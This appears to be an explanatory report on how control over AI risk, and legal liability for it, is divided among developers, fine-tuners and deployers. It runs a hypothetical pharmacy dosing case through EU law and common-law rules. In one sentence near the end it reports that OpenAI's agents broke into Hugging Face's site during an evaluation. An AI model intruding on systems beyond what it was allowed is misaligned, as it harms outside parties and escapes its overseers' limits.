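# Measuring control over risk across developers, fine-tuners and deployers of AI models

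## The parties in an AI supply chain and what each can change

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations that build, adapt, supply and use an AI model. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce text and, increasingly, to act through other software. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Most businesses that use such models rent or download one that another company trained, and sometimes a third company has adapted it first.

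When an AI system involving several companies harms someone, the injured person, the regulator and the companies need to know how much control over the risk each company had. Control over risk means the power to raise or lower the chance or severity of a harm, whether or not the party used it. Because nobody can observe that power directly, an investigator has to look at which party could change which part of the system and what records those changes left.

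### The parties

The developer trains the original model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and so changes its weights. The deployer uses the model in a product or operation, and usually writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user types) and decides which other software the model may operate.

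Papers divide the supply chain into different roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds an integrator, which builds the model into an application before a deployer uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company that adapts the model the "deployer" and the business that runs it the "user". It also includes the recipient, who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it. The word "deployer" in one paper can therefore refer to what another paper calls a fine-tuner.

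One company can fill several roles. A large technology firm may train a model, build a product on it and use that product itself. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) notes that a deployer that fine-tunes a model also acts as a downstream developer. A company other than the developer may also run the model. Amazon's Bedrock service runs other companies' models on Amazon's machines, and according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot access the accounts where their models run.

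In a hypothetical case, a developer hosts a language model on its own servers, and a fine-tuner uses the developer's service to train the model further on pharmacists' conversations. A pharmacy chain writes the system prompt and lets the model order medicines without human approval. The model orders the wrong dose, which injures a patient. In a variant, the developer has published the weights, the fine-tuner has downloaded them, and the fine-tuned model runs on computers the developer cannot access.

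### The means of control

Choices about training data come first and are the most expensive to change. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train the larger of the two models described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It filtered the training text for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The effects of such filtering can last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates it ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Developers usually record their choices in technical documentation, often a "model card" that describes the model's training, test results and known failures. Because the developer writes this document, it is good evidence of what the developer knew but weaker evidence of what it overlooked.

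Fine-tuning changes the weights again, sometimes in ways the fine-tuner did not intend. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which harmless, commonly used training sets eroded a model's safety training. Harmless conversations between pharmacists could do the same. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect and filter the customer's data, but it cannot do so when the customer downloads the model, as *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) noted. Hosting also creates a record, which at OpenAI includes the training settings, the finishing time and the name of the resulting model, according to the company's technical reference. OpenAI keeps the stored job data until the customer deletes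 it. Fine-tuning downloaded weights creates no such record outside the fine-tuner's own files. Existing OpenAI customers can start new hosted training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It can restrict the model to certain subjects, tell it to ask before acting, or leave out a warning the model needed. How firmly the model obeys depends on the developer. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank standing instructions above a user's request when the two conflict. The deployer usually holds the text of the prompt, which is the record of what it told the model. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but its *Deprecations* page set November 30, 2026 as the feature's end date and told customers to move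 the text into their own code. An investigator would start with the pharmacy chain's own version history to learn what its prompt contained on the day of the order.

A tool grant gives a model permission to act through other software, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action. Reed and colleagues separate the choice of goal, which stays with the human user, from the choice of how to reach it, which the user hands to the system. They call the system fully autonomous when it also carries out its decisions without human approval, as in the pharmacy. The developer teaches the model to call outside functions in general, and the deployer decides which functions it can call and whether a person must confirm each call. The records of a tool grant are the function's definition, a log of the model's calls and an entry in the system that received the order. Another company may hold some of these records,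 because data that a model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention rules.

Monitoring means observing inputs, outputs or actions closely enough to detect harm and possibly stop it. How much a hosting developer sees depends partly on its contract with the customer. By default OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days, so its copy may already be gone if an injury comes to light in the sixth week. Approved customers, such as a pharmacy chain handling health data, can choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps neither. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across many interactions and passes the company only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full content. OpenAI reserves the right in its data rules to withdraw these terms from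 a particular customer, on notice, where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. A developer in this position sees very little but could see more with cause, and both facts affect how much control it had.

A host can also replace the model or add a safeguard for every customer at once. A new version of the model may fix the dosing error, or it may introduce one into a system that the fine-tuner tested on the old version. OpenAI puts dates in the names of many model versions, so anyone who logs the full name can tell which version produced an answer.

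Withdrawing access is the bluntest of these means. A host can slow a customer's requests, close the account or retire the model, and these actions normally leave an account record or a dated public notice. According to OpenAI's notice on fine-tuning, a customer's fine-tuned model also stops working once OpenAI retires its base model.

### Who can use which means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with all their data and code. Four access modes are enough for questions of control.

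| Means of control | Used inside one company | Hosted by the developer | Hosted with fine-tuning | Released as downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and original weights | That company | Developer | Developer | Developer, until release |
| Fine-tuning | That company | Developer | Fine-tuner; the developer can screen the data | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
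| System prompt | That company | Deployer | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Tool grant | That company | Deployer; developer for tools it hosts | Deployer; developer for tools it hosts | Whoever runs the copy |
| Monitoring | That company | Developer and deployer, within the contract's terms | Developer and deployer, within the contract's terms | Whoever runs the copy |
| Updates | That company | Developer | Developer for the base model; fine-tuner by retraining | Developer can publish one; each holder decides whether to install it |
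| Withdrawal of access | That company | Developer for any customer; deployer for its own product | Developer, including for models built on its own; deployer for its own product | Each holder for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

The two hosted columns assume that the developer runs the machines. If a cloud company runs them, some of the developer's entries apply to that company instead or depend on its settings. For example, AWS offers customers one setting under which it keeps and shares no data and another that lets it share data with the model's developer. Some models require the second setting.

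A company can lose control of a model even if it never publishes the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running in the Pentagon's classified networks (Newsday, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company said it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after deployment. Anthropic was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize how little it could do. If its account is right, the developer's column in the table depends on who operates the computers, not only on whether the weights are secret.

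### Why a host can withdraw a model and nobody can recall a download

A customer of a hosted model sends requests to the host's servers, which run the model and return its answers, so the customer never receives the weights. The host can withdraw the model by no longer answering requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model as controls available to the host. Each of these depends on requests passing through the host's servers, so the host loses all of them for any copy that someone downloads.

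A released model, by contrast, is a file. The larger gpt-oss model takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Neither needs to contact OpenAI to work. The developer can ask a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face to take the file down, which deters casual users. But this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, which they can share directly, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) observed. Releasing a corrected version likewise helps only those who choose to install it.

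Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so mainly well-resourced organisations can do it. A small pharmacy software firm with a copy of a frontier model might be free to retrain it but lack the resources to do so.

A developer of downloadable weights has full control over the risk before release, including the choice not to publish, but gives up direct control over later use once the weights are out. Teichmann describes EU law as relaxing some of the developer's duties roughly because of this loss of control. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harm, imitating an attacker. It published the weights after its safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk. Evidence of a developer's control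 over released weights therefore comes mostly from what it tested, filtered and decided before release.

### Preventing, causing, being at fault and paying

Discussions of AI harm often merge four separate questions: who could have prevented the harm, who caused it, who was at fault, and who must pay. Control over risk concerns the first question.

All three companies in the hosted pharmacy case could probably have prevented the injury. The pharmacy chain could have required a pharmacist to approve each order, the fine-tuner could have tested the finished model on doses, and the developer could have screened the training conversations or, if warned, shut the model off. These powers are of little use without knowledge, which is divided among the parties in the supply chain. Developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them, while deployers know the use but may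 never hear of the failure modes. A developer that doesn't know its model is ordering medicines has no reason to shut it off. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) accordingly assigns each task to parties with enough information, capability or opportunity to act on it, or substantially more than others in the supply chain.

Causation concerns what made a difference to the outcome. By giving the model a tool for placing orders, the chain helped cause the wrong order wherever the dosing error came from, since the model could have ordered nothing without it. The error might come from the original training, the pharmacists' conversations, a badly worded prompt or a combination of these. For example, a model might dose correctly until a particular prompt triggers a habit learned in fine-tuning, in which case changing any one contribution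 would have prevented the injury. A party can also have power over an outcome without having caused it. A cloud company that could cut off the model had the power to prevent the injury, even if nothing it did made the dose wrong.

Fault compares a party's conduct with what a careful party would have done. Suppose the developer had found that its model misreads dosages and had plainly told its customers. The model might still be a cause of the injury, but the chain that ignored the warning would be the one at fault. Monitoring complicates the comparison. As Reed and colleagues point out, a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors closely collects evidence against itself and takes on a duty to step in. Counting only the control that companies exercised would reward those that chose not to look, so the definition of control over risk includes power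 that companies had but did not use.

A party can have a duty to pay for reasons unrelated to what it can change. Some legal duties require a result, so in theory the reason for failure is irrelevant, while others require only reasonable care. Contracts also move responsibility. For example, OpenAI's customers with zero data retention become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to signs that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, and warns that risk management suffers when the party responsible for it lacks practical control. That party may be small. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that businesses dealing directly with customers may lack the power or access to fix every risk in what they sell.

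When the weights have been downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor the model or shut it off, so its power to prevent the injury ended on the day of release. The developer's causal role doesn't change, because the same weights, trained further on the same conversations, produce a model with the same tendency to get the dose wrong. Whether the developer was at fault now depends on what it knew and did before it published the weights.

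## What European law counts as control

European Union law has no single test of who controls an AI system, so the same company can count as in control under one law but not another. Under product liability law, the test is what a manufacturer supplied, approved or can still update. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, it is who changed a system's purpose or heavily retrained a model. Under data protection law, it is who decided why and how to use personal data. The EU text that went furthest in dividing a loss among parties according to their control never became law.

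### Degrees of control in the 2020 resolution

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a regulation on liability for AI systems, and attached a complete draft. The Commission never proposed that regulation, so the draft has no legal force. The draft used control both to justify holding a company liable and to set its share of the liability.

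Under the draft, an operator of an AI system is liable because it controls a risk, much as a car's owner is. A frontend operator exercises some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service. In the hosted pharmacy case, the pharmacy chain is the frontend operator, and the developer, which runs and updates the model, looks like a backend operator. Parliament recognised that a backend operator could have more control than the business that visibly decides to use the system. The fine-tuner is harder to classify because it may have trained the model once and handed it over, whereas a backend operator's role is continuous.

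Article 3(g) defines control as any action of an operator that influences how the system operates, and therefore how much the operator exposes other people to the risk. Writing a system prompt, granting a tool and installing an update all count as control. It is less clear whether an unused power counts. A developer that could have shut the model off and didn't has taken no action, although the article also mentions the level of influence an operator "has".

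Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable however careful they had been. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving that they chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. An investigator could check most of this from purchase records, logs and version histories.

Where a system had several operators, Article 11 made them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person could claim the whole sum from any one of them. Under Article 12, an operator that had paid in full could then recover part of the money from the others, in proportion to their "respective degrees of control" over the risk. If one operator couldn't pay, the others covered its share.

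The draft gives no scale for measuring those degrees. Article 3(g) makes the effect of an operator's action depend on the operator's level of influence over the risk, which is nearly circular as a definition of control. It lists no factors and gives no rule for comparing a training decision made two years ago with a decision last week to give the model access to a tool. Suppose a court awards the injured patient €600,000. The chain argues that the developer should bear 70 percent because it shaped how the model doses and could have changed that any day. The developer argues that the chain should bear 70 percent because it alone decided to let orders through without a pharmacist's approval. Both arguments fit the wording, and the court's choice between them shifts €240,000 from one company to the other. Later proposals for a single responsible operator try to spare the injured person this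 comparison.

The formula would also have missed many developers. The draft excluded any backend operator whose liability the 1985 product liability law already covered, and it would have been up to an operator who had paid compensation to pursue the producer under that law. When the weights have been downloaded, the developer provides no continuing service, so it isn't a backend operator. The chain would then be the clearest operator, and perhaps the only one. Parliament warned that the opacity of AI systems could make it impossible to identify who controlled a risk, and called for better traceability.

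### Manufacturer's control

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces the 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

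"Manufacturer's control" is a defined term in this directive, and a manufacturer can have it in two ways:

- It integrates, connects or supplies a component, or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. Components include software updates.
- It has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through another company.

The ability to update a product counts as control even if the manufacturer never uses it. But the definition doesn't mention a host's other powers, such as monitoring use or closing accounts. These matter only indirectly, for example because a company that can close accounts can usually update its model too.

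According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. It does consent if it presents another company's service as part of its product. The European Union gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video application that the buyer has to download from someone else's website. The television's manufacturer remains liable for defects in the application, alongside the company that made the application. A developer has therefore probably consented to the chain's tool for ordering medicines if it advertised that tool as part of its own service, but probably not if its model can merely call outside functions in general.

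A manufacturer normally isn't liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a substantial modification within its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, a court judges the product's safety as of the day that control ends rather than the day of sale.

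In the hosted pharmacy case, a developer that introduces the dosing error by replacing the base model is plainly in control. The logged name of the model version would be the most useful evidence.

The case is harder when the fine-tuner has downloaded the model, because the developer can't install anything on the fine-tuner's computers but can still publish corrected weights. Read literally, the definition requires only that the developer be able to supply an update, so it might remain in legal control years after losing technical control. But according to the recitals, the directive creates no duty to issue updates, and the manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if the owner failed to install one. A developer that published a correction would therefore have a good defence, and a stronger one than a developer that knew about the error and published nothing. The second developer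 could still argue that new base weights don't repair a copy that somebody else has retrained, because the fine-tuner would have to repeat its training on them. The directive doesn't mention model weights, and no court has applied it yet.

### Component makers, modifiers and open-source developers

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A pharmacy chain that assembles an ordering system from a model, a system prompt and a set of tools could therefore be a manufacturer, although it sells no software. If it instead buys a finished ordering assistant from the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner is the manufacturer, even if the chain grants the same tool permissions. The chain is then an ordinary business user, which the directive doesn't cover, and the patient would have to sue it under some other rule of national law, usually by proving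 fault.

The developer's model is probably a component of the ordering system. Components can be intangible, and they include "related services", which are digital services without which the product can't perform one of its functions. A hosted model fits this definition well because the ordering system can't order anything without it. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The component's manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The developer would argue that the defect was the chain's decision to let the model order medicines without approval, while the chain would argue that the model got the dose wrong.

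A company that modifies a product can also take on a manufacturer's liability. The modification has to be substantial, which the directive defines by whatever threshold product safety law sets for that kind of product. If there is no such threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
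- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Anyone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This works well for refurbished machines, since someone who replaces a bicycle's brakes can show that the frame was already cracked. A fine-tuner has no such separate part, because training on pharmacists' conversations can change weights that the model also uses for everything else. To use the defence, the fine-tuner would have to show that the original model made the same dosing errors.

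Hosted fine-tuning seems to stay within the developer's control, because the developer accepts the fine-tuner's data and runs the training on its own machines. If so, the fine-tuner doesn't become a manufacturer through the modification rule, though it may still be a manufacturer because it developed the finished product or put its name on it. The developer also can't defend itself by saying that the fine-tuning introduced the defect after the original model was released.

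When a fine-tuner downloads a model's weights, the developer doesn't see the modification but may have authorised it. Many open licences expressly allow anyone to alter the model, which goes further than not prohibiting changes. But a licence granted to the whole world isn't a decision about any particular change, and it would be odd if a developer controlled every later version of its model because it had agreed to all of them in advance. A court could decide either way. If the developer foresaw in its risk assessment that customers would specialise the model for pharmacies, the fine-tuner can also argue that its modification wasn't substantial.

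The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. It still covers products that a business gives away in the course of its trade, so software isn't excluded just because it's free of charge. Uploading software to a public repository doesn't in itself count as commercial supply, but charging money for it does, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

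If a university published the model without any commercial purpose, the patient couldn't claim against the university under the directive, but could claim against a company that built the model into a commercial product. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services. It is also unclear whether weights published without the training code count as open-source software, which the recitals describe as software with openly shared source code. The exclusion has little to do with control, since the university had as much power over the training as a commercial developer would have had.

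Where several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and contracts between the companies can't reduce the patient's rights. The directive leaves it to national law to divide liability among the companies, and doesn't take up Parliament's idea of degrees of control. It prevents a manufacturer from recovering money from a small software supplier if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

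### When the new rules begin

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old law continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published on 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

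An older product stays under the 1985 law, so the model in the pharmacy case could fall under the old rules while an ordering system first used in 2027 falls under the new ones. A substantial modification legally creates a new product, and the recitals extend this to software updates and changes caused by an AI system's continuous learning. The date of a model update may therefore determine which law applies.

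The directive needs national legislation to take effect, and many countries are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished their legislation (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only initial steps and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and a press release the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), the law takes effect on 9 December, covers AI systems and excludes non-commercial open-source software. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient may have to rely on older national rules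 for now.

National laws will also differ on whether manufacturers are liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. The directive lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that a defect was undiscoverable, given the state of science while the product was within its control, but member states may depart from this rule. Reed Smith found that Germany would keep the defence for most products and that Finland would continue to do without it. A developer that hosts a model for pharmacies in both countries could thus be liable for an undiscoverable error in Finland but not in Germany.

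### How the AI Act turns a modifier into a provider

The AI Act imposes safety duties and fines but doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. Its central roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The strictest duties for AI systems fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices.

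Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies the system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

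The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Under product liability law, by contrast, the original manufacturer and the modifier may both be liable to the patient.

In the pharmacy case, the result depends on what the chain says the system is for. Software that only restocks shelves is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that chooses a dose for a particular patient may be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk. If the chain took a general-purpose assistant and gave it that job, Article 25 would make the chain the provider. If it built its own ordering system on a bare model, it would be the provider from the start. This is true whether the chain uses the model on the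 developer's servers or downloads the weights and runs it itself. Evidence of the intended purpose would include the instructions for use, the sales material and, in practice, the system prompt.

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider of it. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

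To see how much that is, suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The fine-tuner makes three passes through 100,000 pharmacist conversations of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 300 million tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
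|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning on the conversations | 6 × 70 billion × 300 million | 1.26 × 10²⁰ |

The pharmacists' fine-tuning uses 0.002 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. It would have to be almost 17,000 times larger to reach the threshold, which would mean processing five trillion tokens. A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute threshold: one third of 10²⁵ operations if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, and otherwise one third of 10²³. Even the lower substitute is about 260 times the computing power the pharmacists used.

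The fine-tuner therefore doesn't become a provider of the model under this test, in either version of the case. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first. A fine-tuner that did exceed it would have duties only for its own modification, such as adding its new training data to the existing documentation. A company can apply the test using its own records, without arguing about the model's behaviour. But the test measures only training compute, and experiments have found that small training runs can change a model's behaviour considerably. System prompts and tool grants use no training compute. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies a developer's paperwork, but it would be a poor guide to who controlled the dosing risk.

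In June 2026 Parliament approved the regulation amending the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the regulation as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Article 25 is among the postponed provisions. The duties for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. If the pharmacy chain's system counts as a medical device and injures a patient in 2027, Article 25 won't yet have made the chain a provider.

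The regulation left the main duties of general-purpose model developers in place. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as the researcher Risto Uuk explained to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. For now, the AI Act therefore covers the developer more fully than the companies closer to the patient.

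### Purposes and means in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the main responsibility for personal data to the "controller", the party that decides the purposes and means of processing it. A "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, the controller decides the essential means, including which data to use, whose data it is, how long to keep it and who may see it. A processor can choose technical details, such as the hardware or software, without becoming a controller.

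Two parties that together decide the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers. The EU's Court of Justice assesses this separately for each stage of processing. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, even though it couldn't see the data itself, because it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from it. The shop wasn't a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that.

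In the hosted pharmacy case, the fine-tuner decided to train on pharmacists' conversations, so it is the controller at that stage for any personal data they contain. The pharmacy chain is the controller for its patients' orders. The developer is probably a processor at both stages if it only follows instructions. If it also keeps patients' data for its own purpose, such as improving its models, it becomes a controller for that use. If the chain and the fine-tuner agree to collect new orders to retrain the model, they are probably joint controllers for the retraining.

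Once the weights are downloaded, the developer receives neither the conversations nor the orders, and its responsibility as a controller is largely limited to the personal data in its original training. This division of responsibility matches the technical facts better than the directive's test of whether a manufacturer can still update its product. An investigator can apply it in practice by asking at each stage who chose the data and for what purpose.

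The GDPR can also require each party involved in the same processing to pay for the entire damage if it is responsible for it in any way. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares according to their responsibility, but like Parliament's draft, the GDPR gives no scale for measuring that responsibility. It also covers only harm that results from a breach of data protection law. If the model misjudges a dose using accurate data that everyone in the chain handled lawfully, the GDPR gives the patient no compensation, even if it clearly identifies the controller.

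### The dispute over new liability rules

The Commission responded to Parliament's 2020 request with a different proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to harm by an AI system. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

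In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the directive's withdrawal, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council, which represents those governments, was very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

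Socialist and Green members want new rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable for harm just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, made the narrower argument that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating its victims. He said victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions.

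On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amending regulation, said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. The centre-right wasn't united, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

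The Product Liability Directive will treat a defective AI product much as it treats a defective phone charger, but it may not cover a model still under internal testing, because it applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Yet a developer testing its own unreleased model has more control over the risk than at almost any later time, since no other company has altered the model or put it to use. The directive also lets only natural persons claim, so the model-sharing company Hugging Face couldn't use it to claim its losses after OpenAI's agents broke into its site during an evaluation in July 2026. The victim of such an incident has to rely on national law and will usually need to prove fault.

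Reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would help injured people prove their claims, provided its final text covered testing. It wouldn't settle how several companies should share a loss, because the 2022 proposal dealt with an injured person's case against a defendant and had no formula for comparing the companies' control.

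## What courts have treated as evidence of control

Judges in common-law countries such as the United States and Canada lack definitions of control like those in EU law, so they rely on older case law about workers, machine parts and accidents with several causes to decide who is responsible for an AI system. Few AI cases have produced a ruling that bears on control. Of the four main ones, two are from the United States, one is from Canada and one is from Germany. Only the Canadian case ended in a final decision.

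### The right to control someone's work

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, but a customer usually doesn't have to pay for harm that an independent contractor negligently causes. This depends mainly on whether the hiring party has the right to control how the worker does the job, as well as what the job should achieve. The right is enough even if the hiring party never uses it. Courts look at who sets the method and hours, who supplies the tools, whether the worker runs a separate business, and who can end the arrangement.

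A language model isn't a legal person, so it can't be anyone's employee, but the test can still apply between companies. Suppose the pharmacy chain hires the fine-tuner to build its ordering assistant. The fine-tuner looks like an independent contractor if the chain asks only for an assistant that orders correctly, and more like an employee if the chain picks the training conversations, approves each version and can demand changes at any time. The contract and the record of who approved each change would be the main evidence. The test has only two outcomes, so a court can't use it to find that the chain had, say, two thirds of the control.

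### Component suppliers

American law also has a rule for companies that make only part of a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's version, under which a component's supplier is liable for harm done by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
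- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Ordinary cooperation doesn't count as substantial participation. The court cited a case in which the judge found that a seat manufacturer hadn't substantially participated in integrating its seats into a car, even though it had designed them together with the carmaker, Saturn.

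The rule matters only if the model is a component. A chatbot that a developer sells to the public under its own name is a finished product, because people can use it as supplied. The same model inside the pharmacy's ordering system is a component, because it can't order medicines until someone gives it instructions and tools. Whether a model is a component therefore depends on how the developer supplied it, since the weights may be identical in both cases.

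*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (*Journal of Tort Law*, 2025) draws on this case law and on the rules for suppliers of raw materials. It proposes that courts consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks, and how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

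These factors can point to different companies. If the model misreads decimal points for every customer, correcting it once in training is probably cheapest, but if it places orders too readily, having a pharmacist approve them would cost less. A developer that advertises its model to pharmacies should foresee dosing errors, while one that offers a general model can more plausibly argue that it could not have foreseen them.

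Downloadable weights resemble raw materials in that the supplier has no say in what others build with them. Courts rarely blame a steelmaker for a badly designed bridge if the steel was of normal quality. But a model that tends to get doses wrong might itself be defective, in which case the patient wouldn't need to show that the developer helped design the ordering system.

### Comparative fault

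Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns a percentage of the blame to each party whose conduct contributed to the harm, often including the injured person. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, lists two main considerations for setting the percentages. One is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk. The other is how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm.

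Control affects both items on this list, though it isn't listed separately. Knowing about the dosing error counts more heavily against a developer that could have corrected it.

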